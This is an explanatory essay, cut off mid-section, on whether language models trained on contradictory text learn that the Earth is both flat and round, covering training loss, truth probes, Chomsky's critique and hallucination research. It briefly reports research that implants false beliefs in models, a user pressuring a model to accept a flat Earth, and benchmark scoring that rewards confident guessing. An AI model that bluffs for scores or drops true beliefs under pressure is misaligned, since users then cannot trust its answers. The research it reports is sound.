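# Whether large language models learn both that the Earth is flat and that it is round, and what this says about their grasp of truth

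## What was claimed about the flat and the round Earth, and how a model is trained

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (New York Times, 8 March 2023) that machine learning programs "can learn both that the earth is flat and that the earth is round". Chomsky and Roberts are linguists, and Watumull is a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. They were criticizing large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. They argued that people can rationally conjecture only certain kinds of explanation, while a language model has no such limit. The reason they gave is that these systems "trade merely in probabilities that change over time".

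The verb "learn" is ambiguous here. A person who learns that the Earth is round comes to believe it, while a program that learns a sentence may only reproduce it. The claim therefore has at least three readings, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Three readings of the sentence

The weakest reading, here called the training reading, is that a copy of a model trained on text in which the Earth is round will say it is round, and a copy trained on text in which it is flat will say it is flat. Two copies that answered differently would confirm this reading, and a copy that answered "round" after seeing only flat-Earth text would refute it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took the sentence this way in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He granted that a model could learn false facts from false data and asked "how could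 it be otherwise?" His point is fair, since a learner whose conclusions did not depend on its evidence would hardly be learning. But Chomsky and colleagues also write that these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Applied to the Earth, that becomes the stronger claim that flat text and round text are equally easy to learn from. Aaronson's question does not address this claim, but an experiment could test it by giving a model equal amounts of both kinds of text and checking whether it favors one answer.

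On the performance reading, a single model with no further training can state and argue both claims. We can confirm this by asking a model to argue for each claim in turn; a model that could not produce a passable flat-Earth argument would refute it. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) gives an example from zephyr-7b-alpha, a small open model. The prompt's premise was that the planet is a single infinite plane and that someone faked or suppressed the evidence. In the resulting story, a group called the Plane Truth Society exposes doctored satellite images and reveals that the Earth's shadow on the moon during an eclipse is straight. Eclipses were not part of the premise, so the model had added a detail that might follow from a flat Earth. Chomsky and colleagues complain that such systems overgenerate, "producing both truths and falsehoods", which fits the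 performance reading best. This is a weak criticism of machines in particular, because any novelist can do the same.

The belief reading, that one model treats both claims as true, would matter most if it held. Confirming it would require finding a model that, outside fiction and role-play, relies on a round Earth in one conversation and a flat Earth in another. For example, it might plot a curved flight path for a pilot and then tell a surveyor that the planet has no curvature to correct for. A model that used the round Earth for every sincere question, and the flat Earth only in fiction or under an explicit supposition, would refute this reading.

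Graders need some care to tell whether a model believes a false claim or is only performing. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe false facts that researchers have implanted in them, includes grading instructions for this. The grader looks for details that would exist only if the false claim were true, and for language that treats the claim as fact rather than a hypothetical. General discussion of the topic does not count. By that standard, the Plane Truth Society is not evidence of belief, because the prompt supplied the story's premise.

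Current assistants do not at first appear to believe that the Earth is flat. In an exchange from *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), a user who claims to be a scientist offers Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, new evidence that the Earth is flat. The model answers that the evidence overwhelmingly supports a sphere, technically an oblate spheroid. This is only modest evidence against the view that the model believes the Earth is flat, because it is one opening answer, which the paper labels an initial refusal. Another message in the paper tries emotional pressure, asking the model to "be vulnerable" and accept a flat Earth. Developers also train assistants further after they have learned from the corpus, so a finished assistant's correct answer is poor evidence of what the text alone taught it.

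The belief reading also sits badly with the essay's own next sentence. If a system has only probabilities, it treats neither claim as true.

### From a corpus to an assistant

A model's corpus is the text developers train it on. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a corpus usually combines text scraped from the web with more carefully curated material such as books and Wikipedia. One public corpus, C4, contains 156 billion tokens of English (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a larger one, Dolma, contains three trillion. Developers filter the scraped text, often with classifiers that favour pages resembling high-quality reference works, so their choices partly determine the share of flat-Earth sentences in the corpus.

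Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the text the model takes in all the preceding tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The corpus supplies the token that did come next. The penalty at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to this token, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The average penalty over a stretch of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

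L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(next token | all preceding tokens)

An algorithm then makes small changes to the model's internal settings, its weights, to lower L, and repeats this over the whole corpus. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little but continue text. Post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages, turns it into an assistant. In the first stage, developers continue training with the same loss as in pretraining, on a special set of instructions and good responses. In the second, they show the model pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected (usually labelled by people), and train it to produce the accepted kind. A preference for one answer over another can first enter training directly at this stage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that base models may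 replicate factual errors in their corpora, and that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and the claim that the Earth is flat is clearly both.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every token as it processes a sentence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the text. To build one for truth, they run labelled true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. They then test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, did this throughout the training of a small experimental model,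 with test sets that were half true and half false. They also describe earlier work on large models, in which a single boundary separates "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome".

If such a probe classified both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round" as true, that would give the belief reading some support. But a successful probe shows only that a classifier can read the property from the activations, and the model may not use it. The property may also be something other than truth. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the simple "truth" found in such work as consistency with the majority of the training examples, and the majority is right about the shape of the Earth.

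### A corpus that says "round" 98 times in 100

Suppose that in some corpus 98% of the sentences about the shape of the Earth end in "round" and 2% end in "flat", and that nothing earlier in the text tells the two kinds apart. Let q be the probability that the model puts on "round", with the remaining 1 − q on "flat". The average loss at that word is

L(q) = −0.98 ln q − 0.02 ln(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.98/q = 0.02/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = 0.98. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats.

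| Probability on "round" | Loss when "round" comes next | Loss when "flat" comes next | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.149 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.098 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The minimum loss is about 0.098 nats per occurrence, and the rare "flat" sentences account for about four fifths of it. A model that gave "round", the true answer, a probability of 99.9% would have a higher loss than one that gave it 98%. If the two words were swapped in the corpus, the loss would be lowest at 98% for "flat". In this setting the minimum depends only on how often each word appears, which supports the training reading.

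The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the theory of penalties for probabilistic forecasts, which began in meteorology. The logarithmic penalty is "strictly proper": its expected value is lowest when, and only when, the forecast equals the actual distribution of outcomes. This holds separately for each context in which the forecaster predicts. The guarantee is useful to a weather forecaster because the outcome is the rain itself, whereas the outcome for a language model is whatever somebody wrote.

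Real base models seem to come fairly close to this ideal. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, and ordinary training should find such an easy improvement. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the match was worse.

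The output also depends on how the software picks words from the distribution. If it draws at random, a model that gives "round" a probability of 98% and "flat" 2% will write "flat" about once in fifty tries. If it always takes the most likely word, the model will never write "flat". Many systems fall between the two, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the 2% in this two-word example shrinks to about one in 2,400. The model has learned the same thing in all three cases, so a model that always answers "round" may still assign some probability to "flat".

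Frequency matching means giving each competing claim the probability with which it occurs in the corpus, and it serves as a baseline in experiments on contradictory text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each occur twice in his main corpora, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A frequency-matching model would put half of its probability on the correct solution and the other half on all possible errors combined. If a model reliably put more than half on the correct solution, the frequencies could not explain that preference.

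*Against All Likelihood* (2026) concludes from the same gap between text and world that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. This is plainly correct for the 98-to-2 corpus. The paper also claims that the probability a model gives a statement reflects only how often similar statements appear in the corpus. That claim depends on what "similar" means. Two sentences can be similar in their wording, in who would write them, or in being false, and the example does not determine which similarity a trained model picks up.

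That is because the example removed all context, and real sentences have some. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that false claims tend to occur together, so a model that recognised "the moon landing was a hoax" as false could raise its probability that "flat" comes later in the sentence. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sentences about the shape of the Earth contain "flat", and that 30 of the 1,000 follow a remark about the moon hoax. If 15 of those 30 contain "flat", so do 5 of the other 970. The best prediction is then 50% "flat" after the remark and about 0.5% elsewhere, which lowers the average loss from 0.098 to 0.052 nats. If the context always determined the word, the loss at that word would fall to zero. So training that only reduces loss still favours a model that picks up on whatever separates flat-Earth pages from the rest, whether that is falsehood or merely the sort of person writing.

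A claim about the Earth's shape also has consequences for sentences on other subjects. A corpus with a 2% share of flat-Earth statements will contain far more text about time zones, long-haul flights and the curved shadow of an eclipse, and the loss covers those words too. It is not obvious that this gives the round Earth an advantage. Lowering cross-entropy is equivalent to shortening the code needed to store the text, and a single round planet might need a shorter code than many unrelated errors. But a flat Earth can be a coherent error, one false rule applied consistently, and the code for such a rule may be just as short. Krestnikov started from the idea of shorter codes and reports that both of his attempts to establish it as the mechanism turned out to measure something else.

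There are three views of what a model learns from contradictory text. The probabilities-only view holds that it learns the statistics of the text, including context, and has no grasp of truth beyond them. The truth-marking view holds that it learns to mark claims as true or false because doing so helps it predict. The speaker view holds that it learns who says what, so "flat" is just how one kind of author finishes the sentence. The views disagree about what happens when both claims are equally common, whether training can make a model hold a plainly false claim, and what the signal that probes detect actually tracks. They also disagree about whether a model sticks to one answer and reasons from it, and about what should count as holding a claim true, a standard that people may not always meet either.

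## The view that models trade only in probabilities

Chomsky and his co-authors base the probabilities-only view on a theory of intelligence, while others base it on what text leaves out or on what companies design chatbots to do. These arguments support different conclusions, and only some of them bear on whether a model can tell that the Earth is round rather than flat.

### The argument of the 2023 essay

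The flat-Earth sentence comes in the middle of an argument about explanation, which Chomsky and colleagues illustrate with an apple. "The apple falls" is a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also names a cause, such as gravity, and implies that without it the apple would not have fallen. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence consists in explaining things as well as describing and predicting them.
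2. Explaining requires saying what is not the case and what could not be the case.
3. People can do this because their minds limit which languages they can learn and which explanations they can rationally conjecture. Criticism then narrows the possibilities further.
4. A language model has no such limits, so it can learn a possible language or an impossible one, and a round Earth or a flat one.
5. It therefore cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible, and its predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".

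An example from one of Chomsky's critics shows why the difference between predicting and explaining matters. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig imagines that every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other. A table can list the number of handshakes when anywhere from zero to nine justices attend. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same numbers, so no observation of the present court could distinguish the formula from the table. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no entry. In these terms, Chomsky's essay claims that a language model is an enormous table.

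The essay's example of a superficial prediction by a model has not held up well. The essay suggested that a model might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. Aaronson complained that its authors had never checked. He tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which seemed to him to interpret it correctly from context. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, likewise reports that models already handled several of the essay's examples.

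This is less damaging to Chomsky and colleagues than it looks, because they call successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience". But that position also means that no correct answer from a model could count against them. They invoke Karl Popper, who said that scientists seek powerful and improbable theories, not highly probable ones. Popper was describing theories, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to words. A model can therefore give a high probability to the sentence "Mass bends space-time" in a physics textbook, even if the theory it states is improbable in Popper's sense.

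### Form without meaning

Three years earlier, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made a different case in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker is trying to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given, because its training data contains only form.

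In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a version of this question.

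The octopus has only the strings of symbols "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", and no planet to compare them to. That is a serious problem for learning what the words refer to, but less serious for telling the two claims apart. The octopus might notice that "round" fits with messages about time zones and shipping routes and that "flat" does not, without ever learning what a planet is.

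Piantadosi gives a reason to expect something like this. A model infers hidden structure because doing so helps it predict the next word, and he compares this to theorems showing that one can sometimes recover the full geometry of a changing system from a partial record of its states. Text is a partial record of human thought, so he finds it "not implausible" that a good learner could recover some of what lies behind the text. This claim is modest and does not imply that the recovered part includes truth.

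Bender and Koller also limit their argument. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code with unit tests, which state what output the code should give for a certain input, provided that someone has equipped the learner to interpret the tests. Datasets in which people have labelled how one sentence relates to another also go beyond form. So the argument applies most directly to a base model trained only on text, and less clearly to an assistant whose developers have trained it on human judgments of its answers.

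They also warn against confusing what speakers mean with how the world is, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. A model that fully understood flat-Earth websites would understand many false statements, so learning what statements mean would not be enough to learn whether the Earth is flat or round.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, put the complaint directly in terms of truth. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* and a short *Correction* to it, they take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth enough to hide it.

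Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to say true things. If it has some, they must come from its design, and its designers made it to produce text that resembles a person's, which is a different aim from accuracy. Hicks and colleagues are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all. They also grant that a model could be right more often than chance, since it imitates people, who are right more often than chance.

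The obvious objection to the case without intentions is that a rock is indifferent to truth too. Its proponents anticipate this and answer that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertion. The case with intentions depends on how models are designed, including their post-training. If developers reward accurate answers over merely plausible ones, they are no longer designing the model only to produce human-sounding text.

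More importantly, this argument doesn't settle the flat-Earth question, because it is possible to know the truth and be indifferent to it. A student padding out an essay may know which sentences are false and leave them in anyway. Even if Hicks and colleagues are right, a model could still represent the difference between the round Earth and the flat one without being built to act on it.

### Evidence from errors

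If models only reproduce the statistics of text, they should repeat popular mistakes. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021) with 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other tests. One would expect this if the false answers came from the training text, since larger models fit that text more closely, including its misconceptions.

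The pattern did not last. DeepMind's base model Chinchilla (2022) was a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher but was trained on over four times as much text. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, with no worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%. DeepMind concluded that modelling the corpus better could by itself bring large gains. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 (2023) point more towards post-training, since the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the large improvement came afterwards. Scores for newer models are hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the corpus.

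These results count against a crude version of the view, that a model must repeat whatever people say most often. They do not refute a version that takes context into account. A question about coughing and heart attacks resembles those on myth-debunking websites, and a model that recognised this could give the debunker's answer.

Kalai and colleagues explain another kind of error, in which a model confidently makes up an answer. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers show that pretraining would cause such errors even if the corpus contained no false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get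 at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

The errors persist through post-training partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

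This work supports the probabilities-only view by showing that ordinary statistical pressures can produce confident falsehoods. But the shape of the Earth, unlike an obscure birthday, comes up constantly in the corpus, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong. Flat-Earth claims fall under their separate heading of "garbage in, garbage out", which they do not analyse formally. Their proposed remedy also needs a model that is more confident when its answers are more often right, and the probabilities of such a model carry information about which answers are true.

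Some theoretical work defines facts without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) sets out a framework, due to Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents has some chance of producing. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. If the source contains both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", both are facts. But this is a definition, and a trained model might still distinguish true statements from false ones.

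### Whether learning either claim means failing to tell them apart

The essay's argument is weakest where it infers "cannot distinguish" from "can learn either". We can use a thermometer to tell cold days from warm ones because it can show either 10 degrees or 30. Aaronson makes much the same point when he asks how a learner given false data could learn anything but falsehoods.

Piantadosi gives a more detailed example. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. She can write one formula that covers both:

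F(r) = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

The formula can "learn" either law. At a distance of 1 the force is 1 whatever α is, but at a distance of 2 it is 1/2 if α is 1 and 1/4 if α is 0. If she measures 1/4 there, the best fit is α = 0, and she has rejected the other law. So fitting a parameter can be a way of choosing between theories, even though the formula allows both.

Chomsky has objected to this kind of flexibility before. In a letter to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he compared language models to a physical theory whose only content is "Anything goes". Norvig had argued that any valid complaint about probabilistic models would have to be that they can express too much, not too little, because a deterministic model is a probabilistic one in which every probability is 0 or 1. Piantadosi answers that two systems that could in principle represent anything may still learn very different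 things from the same data. For example, a simple three-layer network can approximate any computable function, but it predicts text badly.

Probabilities learned from text can also distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that never appeared in that text. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, that the same words in reverse order are not, and that no English speaker had encountered either sentence. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Whether or not this is a good theory of grammar, the model did more than look up what people had already written.

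Still, Piantadosi's example does not settle the matter, because his physicist has measurements from the world and a language model does not. Suppose instead that half of her notebooks are fraudulent and record a force of 1/2 at a distance of 2, while the honest half record 1/4. Fitting the formula to all of them by least squares gives a predicted force of 3/8, which means α = 1/2. This compromise law is false, and nobody believes it. A good physicist would notice that the readings fall into two groups and try to find out which group to trust. The dispute about language models is largely over whether anything in their training leads them to do the same.

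### Whether probabilities exclude belief

The essay's complaint that models "trade merely in probabilities" also depends on probabilities and beliefs being different things, which many philosophers deny. On the Bayesian account, to believe something is to have a degree of confidence in it, and those degrees should obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the Earth is round believes that it is round. Most people's opinions about tomorrow's weather are also matters of probability, and they still count as beliefs.

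This defence of models also has a flaw, because the probability of the next word is different from the degree of confidence in a claim about the world. In the corpus described earlier, 98% of the relevant sentences end in "round" and 2% in "flat". An astronomer who is certain that the Earth is round should still give those probabilities when asked to predict the last word of one of these sentences chosen at random, because she is predicting what people write. If the sentence begins "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is", she should put nearly all the probability on "flat", even though she still believes the Earth is round.

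Output probabilities alone do not show whether a model has a view about the Earth, because a perfect predictor with a firm belief would produce the same probabilities as one with no belief. Evidence of a belief would be something that stays fixed when the speaker changes and shows up when the model is asked to answer for itself or to plan around the facts. The probabilities-only view holds that models have nothing of this kind. That view may be right, but it does not follow from the fact that a model's output is a probability distribution.

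### Impossible languages

The companion claim, that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", is easier to test. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested it in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text to create languages that no human community could plausibly speak, then trained a separate copy of the smallest GPT-2 model on each. Some alterations scrambled the word order, while others were subtler, such as putting the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb. Linguists generally hold that no human language has a grammatical rule that depends on counting words.

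The researchers compared the models by their perplexity, a rescaled cross-entropy loss that is lower for better predictions. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. This is unsurprising for the randomly scrambled languages, because scrambling removes information that any predictor could use. The differences were smaller for the languages with counting rules, which are a fairer test.

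Later studies got different results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, ran similar experiments on 12 languages. GPT-2 could mostly separate a real language from its own impossible versions, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested a wider set of languages and alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions about equally easily. They also found no systematic separation between real languages as a group and impossible ones.

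The experiments suggest that the essay's claim is too strong for some alterations and roughly right for others. They all used a small model from 2019, and larger systems might behave differently. They also have limited bearing on the shape of the Earth, because a preference for grammatical rules that do not involve counting would not give a model a preference for correct astronomy. Plenty of people have also believed that the Earth is flat, so the idea is not impossible for people in the way that a counting-based grammar is supposed to be.

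### What the view predicts for a model trained on both claims

The probabilities-only view makes definite predictions about contradictory text. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of flat-Earth and round-Earth statements, the surrounding text gives no clue to which is which, and both claims fit the rest of the corpus equally well. The view predicts that a model trained on this corpus will match the frequencies, giving each claim about half the probability. With two flat-Earth statements for every round-Earth one, the model would favour "flat" two to one. A larger model or longer training should bring the probabilities closer to the proportions in the corpus, whichever claim is true.

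If context separates the two kinds of statement, the model's answer should change with the wording, topic and source of the text. If the essay's remark about "equal facility" applies to the shape of the Earth as well as to languages, the losses on the two kinds of statement should be similar throughout training.

If a model reliably preferred the true claim when both claims appeared equally often in its training text, that would count against the view that models work only with probabilities, but only once other explanations had been ruled out. The false statements might contradict one another while the true ones agree, or the true ones might be easier to predict. A defender of the view could reply that agreement among statements is itself a statistic of the text. It is, but in that sense so is any pattern a model learns from a corpus. If the view allows all of these patterns, it no longer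 predicts that a model will be unable to tell the two claims apart.

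## The view that models come to mark claims as true or false

Defenders of this view argue that some text is hard to predict without keeping track of which claims are true. If so, a model trained only to predict text would also learn to mark claims internally as true or false.

### Why prediction might reward a record of the truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model needs some internal notion of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes after it. "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about the other planets. A model could memorize this one case, but a general mark for falsehood would also help it predict what follows false statements that never appeared in its training data.

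People write about a world they share, and, as Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models*, they write to achieve goals in it. The Earth's round shape is a common source for texts on time zones, flights and eclipses, so a model that has stored the fact that the Earth is round can predict all of them better. False claims have no such common source unless people copy them from one another, as flat-Earth writers do.

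This reasoning better supports the view that models store facts than the view that they mark claims as true or false. Stored facts would help a model even if its corpus contained no errors. A general mark, which the model computes for any claim it processes, is useful only if the corpus contains falsehoods and knowing that one claim is false helps to predict something else.

Models recover some hidden structure from sequences of symbols. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) cites Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello that maintains an internal representation of the board, and Meta's Llama 2 models, which have structured representations of time and space. These findings make it plausible that models also represent whether claims are true, but they do not show it, because truth is more abstract than the position of a piece on a board.

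Some philosophers object that the standard of correctness for such a record would be the text, not the world. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this objection while granting that building a model of the world may be the most efficient way to learn the text, and that this world model may well be true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) replies in effect that a system can track the truth as a means to an end even if truth is not its goal, and calls this a "live hypothesis". The two positions are compatible, but they would diverge if the corpus were full of flat-Earth books, because a model that stored a flat Earth would then be doing its job well without tracking the truth.

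### A small model that learned to separate true from false

The general argument leaves open how a mark for truth would form. Ravfogel and colleagues built a case simple enough to follow from start to finish. Their training examples are sequences of four symbols, x y x′ y′, in which x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. A true sequence might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a false sequence, a random attribute replaces each correct one, as in "capital of France, Peruvian, Churchill's nationality, Oslo". A sequence is true with probability ρ. Its two attributes are either both correct or both random, which builds in the researchers' premise that false claims tend to occur together.

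The main experiment had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and ρ was 0.99. Suppose a model has memorised every fact and must predict the last symbol. If it ignores whether the first attribute was correct, its best policy is to put about 99% on "British" and spread the remaining 1% over all the attributes. When the sequence is false, this policy gives the attribute that actually comes next a probability of about 1 in 51,200. A model that checks the first attribute can do better by putting almost all the probability on "British" after "Paris" and giving each attribute a probability of 1 in 512 after "Peruvian".

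| Model's policy | Loss on a true sequence | Loss on a false sequence | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores whether the first attribute was correct | 0.010 | about 10.8 | 0.118 |
| Uses it | almost 0 | about 6.2 | 0.062 |

So one bit of information, true or false, removes nearly half of the loss at that symbol. When the number of attributes is large, the saving approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

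which is 0.056 nats at ρ = 0.99 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at ρ = 0.5. The mark is therefore worth most when half of the sequences are false.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on these sequences. It had a single attention layer, which lets the network combine information from earlier symbols, followed by a normalisation step. Training had two phases. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorised attribute a probability of nearly 1 in true and false sequences alike, which produced a very high loss on the false ones. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute in false sequences, which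 lowered its loss.

A simplified version of the model shows how the separation can come about. The attention layer adds the attribute stored for France and subtracts the attribute given in the text. The two cancel if the text gave "Paris", but if it gave "Peruvian", both leave a remainder, which makes the vector of activations longer. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry in the vector is always 3, whatever the sequence, and that a mismatch leaves a remainder of size 4 at right angles to it. The vector's length is 3 after a match and √(3² + 4²) = 5 after a mismatch. Once normalisation has scaled both to length 1, the constant entry is 1 for the true sequence and 0.6 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. The same rescaling shrinks the part of the vector that favours "British", so the model predicts it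 with less confidence. The researchers prove that, without normalisation, no straight boundary would separate the two cases in this simplified model.

The separation still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false, but it took longer. In the fully trained model, it did not appear when every sequence was true. This would be expected if the mark exists to help prediction, since it would not improve predictions on a corpus without falsehoods. Small transformers of two to nine layers showed the same two phases on pairs of ordinary English sentences, though the researchers had again made the sentences in each pair either both true or both false.

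It is less clear whether real text has this property. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the factuality of each event. About 2.1% of the events counted as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is labelled false, though the statement may be true. The figures therefore show that events presented as not having happened cluster together, but not that errors and lies do.

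The false attributes in the experiment were also random, whereas flat-Earth writers all give the same wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that real falsehoods follow patterns. Because "truth" here means only agreement with the majority of examples, the same mechanism would mark "round" as false if most of the corpus called the Earth flat.

### Checks on larger models

The researchers then looked for signs of the same thing in models that other organisations had trained on ordinary text. They tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Shifting the activations in one layer from the average for false sentences towards the average for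 true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context.

The theory predicts the drop after false sentences, but the drop is weak evidence that models mark truth in particular. A model that had only inferred that it was reading an unreliable author, or a game of wrong answers, would behave the same way. The shift in activations is better evidence because it shows that the difference between true and false sentences can affect the output.

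The researchers studied the two phases using snapshots that EleutherAI released from throughout the training of its open model Pythia-6.9B. Each test consisted of four factual statements. The first three were all true or all false, and they measured what happened at the fourth. The probe's score in the table is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

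| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's score | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

This resembles the small model only loosely. The signal for truth grew while the larger model was still memorising facts, and it did not change abruptly. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real corpus keeps supplying new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The experiment with the small model shows that prediction alone can produce a mark for truth, but it remains unclear how larger models come to have anything similar. The researchers describe their mechanism as probably one of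 several.

### How researchers found truth directions

Researchers began looking for such a signal before anyone had explained why it might exist. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model has stored about a question without relying on its answer or on human labels. They started from the idea that truth has a logical structure few other properties share, since a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

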